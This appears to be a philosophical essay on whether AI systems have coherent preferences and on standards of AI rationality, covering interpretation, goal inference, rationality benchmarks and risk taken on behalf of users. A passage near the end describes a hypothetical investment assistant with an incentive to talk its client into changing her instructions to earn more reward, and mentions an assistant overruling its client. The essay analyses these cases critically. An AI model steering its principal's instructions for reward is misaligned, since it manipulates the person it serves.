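Suppose an assistant that books travel picks the train over the plane, the plane over the bus, and the bus over the train. On the interpretation view, the assistant has preferences only if its choices make sense as those of a largely rational agent. So before a tester reports that its preferences are irrational, she has to consider two other possibilities. She may have attributed the wrong preferences to it; perhaps the assistant takes luggage into account, and only the third traveller had a heavy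 suitcase. Or the assistant may have no preferences about transport at all, and therefore no irrational ones.

Davidson compared preference with length. If a surveyor found that one rod was longer than a second, the second longer than a third, and the third longer than the first, she would suspect her measurements, because a scale of length makes sense only if "longer than" is transitive. Davidson thought that attributing preferences depends on transitivity in a similar way.

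The puzzle is most serious if a representation theorem defines what utilities are. Meacham and Weisberg point out in *Rejecting Representationalism* that any agent with utilities in this sense automatically maximises expected utility. No test could then find an agent that had a utility function but failed to maximise expected utility, and telling agents to maximise it would be pointless.

Everyday talk of what machines want seldom mentions the assumption of rationality, so it is easy to overlook. *The Attribution of Rationality to Robots* (Datteri, 2026) criticises experiments on how people interpret robots for studying whether people attribute mental states to them while neglecting whether they attribute rationality. Someone may agree that a robot wants a ball without expecting it to take a sensible route to it, so their agreement tells us little about what they expect the robot to do.

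### How much rationality interpretation needs

The usual reply is that an agent only has to be approximately rational. If the assistant's choices on 200 other trips fit a preference for trains over planes and planes over buses, then booking a bus instead of a train once looks like a mistake, and the tester can attribute both the preference and a failure to act on it.

That answer works well for isolated failures but less well when failures are common. Suppose the assistant picks the train over the plane in 70% of trials, the plane over the bus in 65%, and the bus over the train in 55%. If the three questions come up equally often, ranking train over plane over bus agrees with 60% of the answers, bus over train over plane with 53%, and plane over bus over train with 50%. Even the best of these rankings treats two answers in five as mistakes. A mixture of rankings could reproduce all three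 percentages exactly, but then the assistant would have several sets of preferences instead of one set and many errors.

Meacham and Weisberg object more generally that calling people approximate expected utility maximisers is trivial if the standard of approximation is loose enough. They say the description is interesting only if no equally abstract theory describes people better, and they think prospect theory and several others do. For example, many people will drive across town to pay $40 instead of $50 for groceries, but not to pay $2,285 instead of $2,295 for a computer. An interpreter could reconcile this with expected utility theory by attributing to them a special love of large percentage discounts. But if the interpreter does this for every impulse and habit, "utility" comes to mean whatever part of a preference belief doesn't explain.

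This counts against using expected utility theory as the standard of rationality for interpretation, but an interpretationist can use a weaker standard. She might assume only that an agent usually takes what it believes to be the best means to its ends and seldom chooses in cycles. It would then be an open question whether the agent also satisfies independence. If a model chose A and D in Allais's problem, she could attribute to it a stable taste for certainty without concluding that it had no preferences.

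So the puzzle affects some tests more than others. A test of an axiom is informative if the interpreter didn't need that axiom to identify the preferences. But the less rationality the interpreter assumes, the more interpretations fit the same behaviour.

### Rival beliefs behind the same choices

An agent that satisfies all the axioms may still have beliefs and desires quite different from those that a representation theorem assigns to it. Meacham and Weisberg observe that we can represent a bank machine as a human teller with a tireless work ethic, but representing it this way doesn't make it a human teller.

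The route planner can illustrate the example in Zynda's *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief* of degrees of belief that break the laws of probability. The planner gives a jam a probability of 0.2 and a clear motorway 0.8. Multiplying these by 9 and adding 1 gives 2.8 and 8.2, which can't be probabilities. Now suppose that the planner multiplies each utility by the new number, subtracts the utility once, and adds up the results. The motorway, with a utility of 1 if clear and 0 if jammed, scores

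(8.2 × 1 − 1) + (2.8 × 0 − 0) = 7.2.

The side roads, with a utility of 0.7 in either case, score

(8.2 × 0.7 − 0.7) + (2.8 × 0.7 − 0.7) = 6.3.

These are nine times the expected utilities of 0.8 and 0.7, so the planner makes the same choice. The same holds for any other options.

Zynda infers that only what all such representations share is real. On this view, the planner really does consider a clear motorway more likely than a jam, but it is not a fact that it considers a clear motorway four times as likely. Meacham and Weisberg object that this discards too much, because how much more likely someone thinks one outcome is than another helps to explain, for instance, how long she hesitates before betting on it.

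*Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* offers a way to decide which rivals matter. We normally add the lengths of two rods to find their combined length, but we could record lengths on a different scale and multiply them, and only the notation would change. On this account, Zynda's alternative is also just a change of notation, because its new rule for combining beliefs and utilities compensates exactly for the new scale.

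Other rival interpretations describe a different psychology. Suppose the planner gives a jam a probability of 0.5, but multiplies its utilities by 0.4 when there is a jam and by 1.6 when there isn't. The motorway is worth 0.5 × 1.6 × 1 = 0.8. The side roads are worth 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 1.6 × 0.7 = 0.7. Every choice is again the same, but this planner expects more jams and cares four times as much about journeys on days without jams as on days with them.

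A programmer can open the actual planner's file and read the stored figure of 0.2. If we know an assistant only through its choices, we couldn't tell whether it underestimates a danger or cares little about what happens if the danger is real, so we wouldn't know whether to give it better information or change its goals.

Savage's theorem doesn't rule out such rivals, even though it derives a single set of probabilities. Elliott stresses that a uniqueness result always depends on a chosen decision rule and on assumptions about the functions that go into that rule. Savage's theory assumes that the utility of an outcome doesn't vary with the state of the world, and the second planner violates that assumption.

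### Goals and errors

An interpreter also has to separate what a system wants from how badly it pursues it. Armstrong and Mindermann proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018) that behaviour alone can't do this. Suppose an assistant always books the cheapest flight. Two explanations fit perfectly:

- It wants to save money and always picks the best option by that standard.
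- It wants to spend money and always picks the worst option by that standard.

Armstrong and Mindermann describe behaviour as the result of applying a planner, which turns goals into actions, to a reward function. Maximising a reward R produces the same actions as minimising −R, so an assistant that books cheap flights could be doing either. It could also have no goals and book them out of habit. With a suitable planner, any reward function fits the assistant's bookings.

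Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem. A few extra lines are enough to turn a program that reproduces the assistant's behaviour into one of these artificial pairs of goal and planner. A realistic account of what the assistant wants and where it goes wrong contains more information than the behaviour does, so it will usually be longer than the artificial one.

Interpretationists assume that an agent is rational, which rules out absurd explanations of its behavior, such as that it always chooses the worst option by its own standard. Milder cases are harder to interpret. If an AI assistant picks the first flight on the list whenever fares are close, that could be a bias or a preference for the first flight listed. An interpreter who tries too hard to avoid attributing errors will mistake them for preferences, and will conclude that an assistant that booked the wrong day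 wanted to book that day.

Lewis's requirement helps with people because we know roughly what someone with a human life is likely to want. There is much less agreement about which desires would be reasonable for a language model, whose history consists of text and training. A tester can instead point out a suspected mistake and see whether the model corrects it. A correction would be decent evidence of a mistake if the model defends its choices when it has reason to. It is weaker evidence if the model was trained to please its users, because such a model might give up a real preference just as readily.

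### Comparing an agent with a device

A system may not need a goal-based explanation. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau et al., 2018) turns Dennett's idea into a statistical comparison between two kinds of model. A device model directly describes which outputs follow which inputs, while an agent model assumes the system pursues a goal and derives its actions from that goal. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each kind of model from the observed behaviour. The paper illustrates the method with objects moving around a small grid.

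The same method could apply to a language model that chooses which of two patients to treat. An agent model might explain its choices by a desire to save the younger patient, and a device model by a tendency to name the first patient listed. Suppose both explanations allow for a 10% error rate. In 10 questions the younger patient comes first, and the language model chooses her in 9. Both explanations predict this equally well. In 10 more questions the younger patient comes second, and the language model chooses her in 8. The agent model gives each of those eight answers a probability of 0.9 and each of the other two 0.1, while the device model does the reverse. The agent model therefore makes the second set of answers 9⁶, or 531,441, times as probable. Even someone who initially thought the device model a thousand times more likely should now favour the agent model by about 531 to 1.

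Ruling out one device model doesn't rule out the others. The rule "name the patient with the smaller number" explains these answers just as well as a wish to save the younger patient does. A tester could distinguish the two explanations by giving years of birth instead of ages, so that the younger patient has the larger number. She could also change the task so that saving the younger patient requires a different kind of action. The agent model is most useful when it correctly predicts that a system will reach the same result by new means. A long enough table of inputs and outputs could still match every answer, so the comparison also has to penalise complicated models. The result depends on how the tester sets that penalty and which models she includes.

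A later paper, *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott et al., 2024), measures the degree to which a system is goal-directed by how much better we can predict its choices if we assume that it pursues a given goal, with some randomness, than if we assume that it chooses at random. The imaginary language model chose the younger patient in 17 of 20 cases. The best prediction of this kind gives her an 85% chance of being chosen each time. This is 0.39 bits per choice better than a coin flip, and the most any prediction could gain is 1 bit.

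Such a score is relative to a goal. If a tester may pick any goal after seeing the answers, she can give every predictable system a perfect score by picking one that rewards exactly what it did. MacDermott and colleagues therefore let the tester restrict the goals to certain variables, such as the patients' ages. This is sensible, but it brings back the question of which differences between outcomes may count.

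*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt and colleagues, 2025) addresses part of the problem of telling a model's goals from its errors. The researchers gave models a goal, measured the abilities it required on smaller subtasks, and then estimated how well each model would do if it fully used those abilities. Most models did worse than estimated, so some of their failures came from not applying abilities they had. The method depends on researchers supplying the goal, so it can't identify a goal that nobody gave the model.

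### The charge of over-attribution

Critics think interpretationism attributes minds too readily. The computer scientist John McCarthy, whom Lederman and Mahowald quote, was willing to ascribe beliefs even to thermostats, though he thought this more useful for machines whose workings are hard to follow. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that converses by looking up replies in a database of all possible exchanges. If the right behaviour is enough for having beliefs, this machine has them, which many people find absurd.

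Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, reply that language models aren't literally machines of this kind. The models memorise some of their training text, but their capacity to do so is limited, and they also produce new text. Millière and Buckner worry more that a model may succeed on familiar tasks by using shallow patterns, then fail when someone changes the wording. Lederman and Mahowald's criterion can accommodate this worry, because beliefs and desires don't explain behaviour well if the explanation fails in slightly different circumstances.

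Complex behaviour is a poor sign of complex goals. Viale and Gallagher, in *Enactive Problem Solving and Chatbot Architectures* (2026), recall Herbert Simon's example of an ant crossing a beach. The ant's path is irregular and hard to describe, mostly because the surface of the beach is complex. A language model's prompt can have a similar effect. Given a detailed story about a hospital, the model may produce what looks like a careful moral ranking, even if it is only applying a simple rule to details of the story.

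Interpreters can also attribute too little to an AI system. Millière and Buckner describe a redescription fallacy, in which someone argues that because developers first train a model to predict the next token, predicting tokens is all it does. The argument fails because later training also shapes the model and a training objective doesn't fully describe what a system learned to do.

### Whether internal evidence can replace behaviour

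Behaviour leaves so much open that looking inside a model might be a better way to find out what it believes and wants. Goldstein and Levinstein note that we have far less behavioural evidence about language models than about people, but "perfect internal access". However, someone with the weights can read every number in a model without understanding what the numbers mean, and outsiders don't have the weights of most proprietary models.

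Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that internal evidence alone can't establish what a system believes. Many studies look for belief by training a probe to separate true statements from false ones. One early probe, trained on affirmative statements, failed on negated ones, so it hadn't found a general representation of truth. Later probes generalise better, but a probe trained on the labels "true" and "false" may still be detecting something that usually goes with truth, such as being widely believed by experts. The choice of labels also matters. In the Othello model, researchers got very different results when they classified squares as "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white.

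Friedman and Duede's main example is the difference between believing something and accepting it, which means treating it as settled for some practical purpose. While preparing a defence, a lawyer may accept that her client is innocent without believing it. Both states can guide what she says, and both have to be fairly consistent with her other assumptions. But beliefs should respond to evidence and stay the same across settings, whereas acceptance changes with the practical stakes. To tell them apart in a language model, a researcher has to vary the evidence and the stakes and observe how the model responds.

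The same reasoning applies to desires. Friedman and Duede discuss an account of desire that Cappelen and Dever take from Schroeder. On this account, a system that desires something tends to act to bring it about, to believe that it is good, and to notice information that bears on it. Finding a direction in a model's activity that correlates with its choices doesn't establish these connections.

Friedman and Duede are right that an internal state counts as a belief or desire partly because of what it does across many situations. But internal evidence is still more than a supplement to choice data, because no amount of choice data could distinguish the two route planners with different beliefs about jams. A researcher who suspected that a model's activity stored a probability could change that activity and see whether both the model's forecast and its route changed. If only the route changed,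 she might have found part of the model's desires instead of a belief.

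## What it means to call an AI system rational

Suppose a retired client asks an AI assistant to invest her savings. The assistant ranks portfolios by the earlier formula for weighing return against risk, with a low risk aversion β of 0.003. It therefore buys the risky portfolio from the earlier example, with an expected return of 10% and a standard deviation of 30%, instead of the safe one. The client is much more cautious. Her choices fit a β of 0.011, so she would refuse the risky portfolio and choose the safe one.

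Whether the assistant is rational depends on the standard:

- Coherence: its choices fit together. The assistant passes, because it applies one formula throughout and so maximises the expected value of one utility function.
- Correctness: it gives the right answer to decision problems whose goal is stated. The assistant passes, because it never miscalculates.
- Bounded optimality: it does as well as any program could on the same machine in the same time. The assistant is fast enough to pass if we measure success by its own formula.
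- Fidelity: it chooses as the person it acts for would want. The assistant fails.

An AI system's developer and its client could agree on everything the system did and still disagree about whether it is rational. *(Ir)rationality in AI* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2023) reports that AI research has no unified definition of a rational agent. It adds that language models can look irrational because people judge them by measures that differ from their training goals.

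### Doing well in limited time

In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian start from the perfectly rational agent, which maximises expected utility at every instant. No such agent exists outside trivial environments, because computing a choice takes time. A program might instead find the best action eventually, but a chess program of this kind could take 10⁵⁰ times too long. A program could also work out which calculations are worth doing, but this is often harder than solving the original problem.

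Russell and Subramanian therefore judge whole programs instead of single decisions. A program l* is bounded-optimal if

l* = argmax V(l, M, E), over all programs l in L_M.

Here M is the machine, L_M is the set of programs it can run, and E is the environment. V(l, M, E) is the utility of the outcome when M runs program l in E, or the expected utility if the outcome is uncertain. The argmax is the program with the highest V.

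Suppose a machine can run only three trading programs. A careful one takes a minute per offer and is always right. A quick one takes five seconds and is right 90% of the time, and a crude one takes a second and is right 70% of the time. Each right decision earns $10 and each wrong one loses $10. Offers arrive every five seconds and stay open for a minute. In an hour, the careful program handles 60 offers and earns $600. The other two handle all 720, earning about $5,760 for the quick program and $2,880 for the crude one. The quick program is bounded-optimal because it earns the most of the three, even though it gets one decision in ten wrong. If offers arrived only once a minute, the careful program would earn the most, making $600 an hour against about $480 for the quick program and $240 for the crude one.

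The earlier agent that judged gambles from ten samples could also be bounded-optimal, if drawing more samples made it miss too many decisions. Yet it violates independence, so failing a test of the axioms doesn't prove that a better program was possible for that machine.

The definition lets the designer choose the utility function. If V measured the investment assistant's success by its client's preferences, a program that used her β would outperform the assistant.

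### Exams in rationality

Benchmarks presented as tests of rationality mostly test correctness. *STEER* (Raman, Amouyal and colleagues, 2024), an early example, lists 64 elements of economic rationality, from addition to finding equilibria in games, and tests 49 of them with 24,500 multiple-choice questions. The 14 models tested are now long out of date. Those with fewer than 40 billion parameters did not reliably beat random guessing. GPT-4 Turbo, which had written the questions, came first throughout. It scored very well on the easier levels but did no better than random guessing when it had to find the best response to an opponent's move.

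Every question has exactly one correct answer, so it must specify the chooser's preferences. A transitivity question, for example, must state that the chooser prefers A to B and B to C, then ask which of A and C the chooser prefers. A model may answer such questions perfectly and still choose A over B, B over C, and C over A when a tester asks for its own choices.

Where the axioms leave the answer open, the answer key assumes a risk-neutral chooser. Raman and colleagues adopted this as a simple reference point and don't claim that it suits every circumstance. A cautious investor with coherent preferences would therefore lose marks. The element called "independence" is the independence of irrelevant alternatives, not von Neumann and Morgenstern's axiom of the same name.

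*Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a wider range of tasks, drawn from psychology, cognitive science, decision-making, economics, game theory and the study of group behaviour. They include puzzles with tempting wrong answers, tests for well-known biases, games between copies of one model, and questionnaires. The more advanced models, such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek v2.5, beat people on the puzzles and on most of the decision biases. People did better at inductive, deductive and causal reasoning. In game theory, only one model, Google's text-bison, scored higher than people (0.78 against 0.72).

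Some of these scores have little to do with how a model chooses. The questionnaires ask models to describe themselves, so a model can raise its score by claiming to enjoy hard thinking. Every model rated itself a more rational decision-maker than people rate themselves.

The games have a different problem. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. When the game is played once, the benchmark counts betrayal as rational. When it repeats indefinitely, the benchmark rewards high joint payoffs, which come from cooperation. A model that always cooperates therefore gets the lowest score in the single-round game and a high score in the repeated one. Game theorists have good reasons to treat the two games differently, but those reasons apply only if each player cares solely about its own payoff. A model that also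 cares about the other player could have coherent preferences and still fail the single-round game.

Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the models' training data may have included similar questionnaires. Even without that problem, a high score on either benchmark would be poor evidence of coherent preferences. Most of the questions are graded against an answer key, but testing for coherence requires comparing a model's answers with one another.

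### Whether machines ought to be coherent

A toaster isn't irrational for lacking coherent beliefs. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are language models rational?*, call it arational, meaning that the norms of rationality don't apply to it. An agent is irrational if those norms apply to it and it fails to meet them. Anyone who criticises a language model for contradicting itself therefore has to explain why the norm against contradiction applies to it.

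Hofweber and colleagues argue that whether a language model can be judged rational depends on how developers trained it. They assume that the model's internal states represent the world and ask whether any of those states are beliefs. A false belief is defective, whereas there is nothing wrong with imagining, falsely, that one is head chef at a French restaurant. In the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text, and a state that helps it predict serves its purpose whether or not it represents the world truly. The text is also full of contradictions, so a model that learned it well would contradict itself too. They conclude that a model with only this training is generally arational, meaning neither rational nor irrational. If developers then train it to be truthful, its internal states also have the purpose of representing the world truly. Contradictory beliefs can't all be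 true, so this model ought to avoid them.

They extend the argument to degrees of belief. To measure a model's confidence in a statement, they ask the model whether it is true and divide the probability of a "yes" by the combined probability of a "yes" or a "no", counting equivalent phrases. If a model says yes 45% of the time, says no 15% of the time and otherwise avoids the question, its confidence is 0.45/0.60, or 0.75. If it says yes and no equally often when asked about the opposite statement, its confidence in that statement is 0.5. The two figures should add up to 1, but they add up to 1.25.

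The earlier forecaster, who gave rain and no rain 60% each, could reduce the total squared error by lowering both figures to 50%, whether or not it rains. In 1998, the philosopher James Joyce proved that any incoherent degrees of belief can similarly be replaced by coherent ones that are more accurate whatever turns out to be true. A system that aims at the truth therefore has a reason to be coherent even if nobody is trying to exploit it.

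The weak point is the claim that training gives a model this aim. Hofweber and colleagues admit that human raters reward what they believe is true, which is sometimes false. They also describe a follow-up experiment in which a model was trained on partly synthetic text with a known amount of inconsistency. The model's probabilities tracked this inconsistency. They take this result as largely favouring the idea that rational norms influence models, but a model that merely copied the patterns in its text would produce the same result.

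Accurate beliefs have to be consistent because the world contains no contradictions. This argument doesn't transfer easily to desires, which its proponents leave for later work. A ranking of two portfolios has no comparable fact to match, unless the model is supposed to match someone's preferences. People's preferences can form cycles, and a model that predicted them perfectly would reproduce those cycles.

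Besold and Uckelman (2018), in *Normative and Descriptive Rationality*, argue that rationality plays a different normative role for machines than for people. For people, its norms prescribe how they ought to reason, regardless of how they actually do. According to Besold and Uckelman, AI researchers also use rationality as a standard, but base it on how people actually reason, because they want machines to reason the same way. This account fits only part of the field. Besold and Uckelman exclude systems such as machine translators, and a client doesn't want an investment assistant that makes the same arithmetic mistakes she does.

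They also propose calling utility maximisers "ethical" instead of "rational", since otherwise nobody could be rational but unethical. This is unconvincing, because a burglar can maximise his own utility. Their more useful point is that a standard for machines depends on what people want them to do. A researcher who uses a model as a stand-in for human subjects wants it to have human biases, and *STEER* lets its users grade models on those biases.

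### Taking risks for other people

An AI assistant can act on behalf of its user or of those who control thousands of copies of it, such as designers and regulators. Thoma, in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, calls the choice between them the moral proxy problem and argues that it matters especially for decisions that involve risk. Designers usually score each outcome by how well it meets a system's goals, then build or train the system to maximise the average score. This makes the system neutral about risk to those goals.

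In one of Thoma's examples, an automated rescue centre can send its team to either of two accidents. At one, it will certainly save one person. At the other, it has an even chance of saving three people or nobody. A risk-neutral system chooses the gamble, which saves 1.5 people on average. She thinks many people would save the one person for certain, and that doing so is neither irrational nor immoral.

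The gamble looks better to a designer who has to settle 100 such cases at once. The safe policy would save 100people, while always gambling would save 150 on average. If the cases are independent, the chance that gambling saves fewer than 100 is below 0.5%. Thoma concludes that a system acting for designers should be risk-neutral, while one acting for its users may have to be cautious.

The odds determine how many cases it takes before gambling is almost certain to save more people than the safe policy. Thoma points out that a risk-neutral system would still gamble if the chance of saving three people were only 34%. Over 100 cases, gambling would save fewer people than the safe policy about 46% of the time. It would take more than 30,000 cases to bring that chance below 0.5%.

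The assumption of independence also fails for investments. If 10,000 clients held equal amounts in separate, unrelated portfolios as risky as the one above, their average return would have a standard deviation of only 0.3%. If the assistant put all of them into the same portfolio, the standard deviation would be 30%, and one crash would hit every client. Even when the average is reliable, a client can lose her savings while others gain. The argument for risk neutrality is therefore much weaker for the investment assistant than for the rescue centre.

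Thoma suggests that systems acting for their users could have adjustable risk settings. If designers don't know a user's attitude to risk, they could assume the most cautious reasonable one. She thinks both solutions to the moral proxy problem have drawbacks. Cautious systems may be almost certain to do worse in total, but risk-neutral ones make decisions that users would never have made themselves and have to live with.

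### Against expected utility as the standard

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that expected utility theory is the wrong standard for AI systems. They rely partly on objections from Thornley and Bales that an agent with gaps in its preferences need not be exploitable, and that almost any behaviour maximises some utility function.

Computational limits are one objection to judging AI systems by the axioms of rational preference. Camara (2022) found that, for a large class of utility functions, no agent can feasibly compute choices that both satisfy the axioms and maximise the function. The agent can approximately maximise the function if it violates the axioms, but it must give up even that to obey them. A system that violates the axioms may therefore serve its original goals better than one that obeys them.

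Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think the theory's deeper problem is that it doesn't assess the preferences themselves. An agent can use the theory to work out how to get what it wants, but a society can't use it to decide when it is acceptable to give up equality for efficiency.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would prefer systems that are coherent only within a task. Suppose an investment assistant receives a reward of 4 a day when its client tells it to be cautious and 7 a day when she tells it to seek growth. If it maximises its total reward over time, it has an incentive to talk the client into changing her instructions. They propose giving such a system complete preferences among outcomes that share the same sequence of instructions, and no preference between outcomes with different sequences. The assistant would then do its best under either instruction without preferring one to the other.

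They concede that it is unclear how to build this at scale. A system can also influence something it has no preference about. An assistant with no preference about the client's instructions could still steer her towards growth by accident, for instance through the wording of its reports.

### The best reply for the axioms

A defender of the axioms can accept much of this criticism. The investment assistant isn't a counterexample, because the axioms don't specify whose utility function a system should use. They also don't require risk neutrality. As Thoma notes, many economists treat utility as whatever function represents an agent's preferences, and that function can reflect caution about the agent's own goals. Giving the assistant the client's β would correct its fault without violating any axiom.

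The difficulty of computing expected utilities is a serious objection if every system has to calculate them, but the axioms can also serve as a standard for comparing designs. Russell and Subramanian use expected utility this way. A bounded-optimal program, meaning the best program a given machine can run, may violate the axioms, but a designer who ranks programs by expected utility needs a coherent ranking of their results.

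The defender's strongest point is that incoherence can reveal unfaithful choices even when the tester doesn't know what the client wants. Suppose an assistant compares 100 pairs of portfolios in both orders and changes its choice in 14 of them, the rate that Buchanan and Foster found for trade-offs between risk and return. If the client has a firm preference in every pair, at least 14 of the 200 answers are wrong, so the tester can find a minimum error rate without knowing those preferences. The true rate may be far higher, since this test would find no errors in the assistant with the wrong β.

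The argument works only for axioms that the client's own preferences satisfy. Hardly any client cares which portfolio comes first in a list, so order effects are safe to count as errors. But if the client can't rank two portfolios, her preferences are incomplete and neither answer is wrong, so the assistant would do better to tell her that the choice is hers. Independence is the hardest case. If she knowingly prefers A and D in Allais's problem, an assistant that satisfies independence must get at least one of her choices wrong. The defender can reply that she is making a mistake, as Savage decided he had, but an assistant that overrules her for that reason is no longer simply acting on her behalf.
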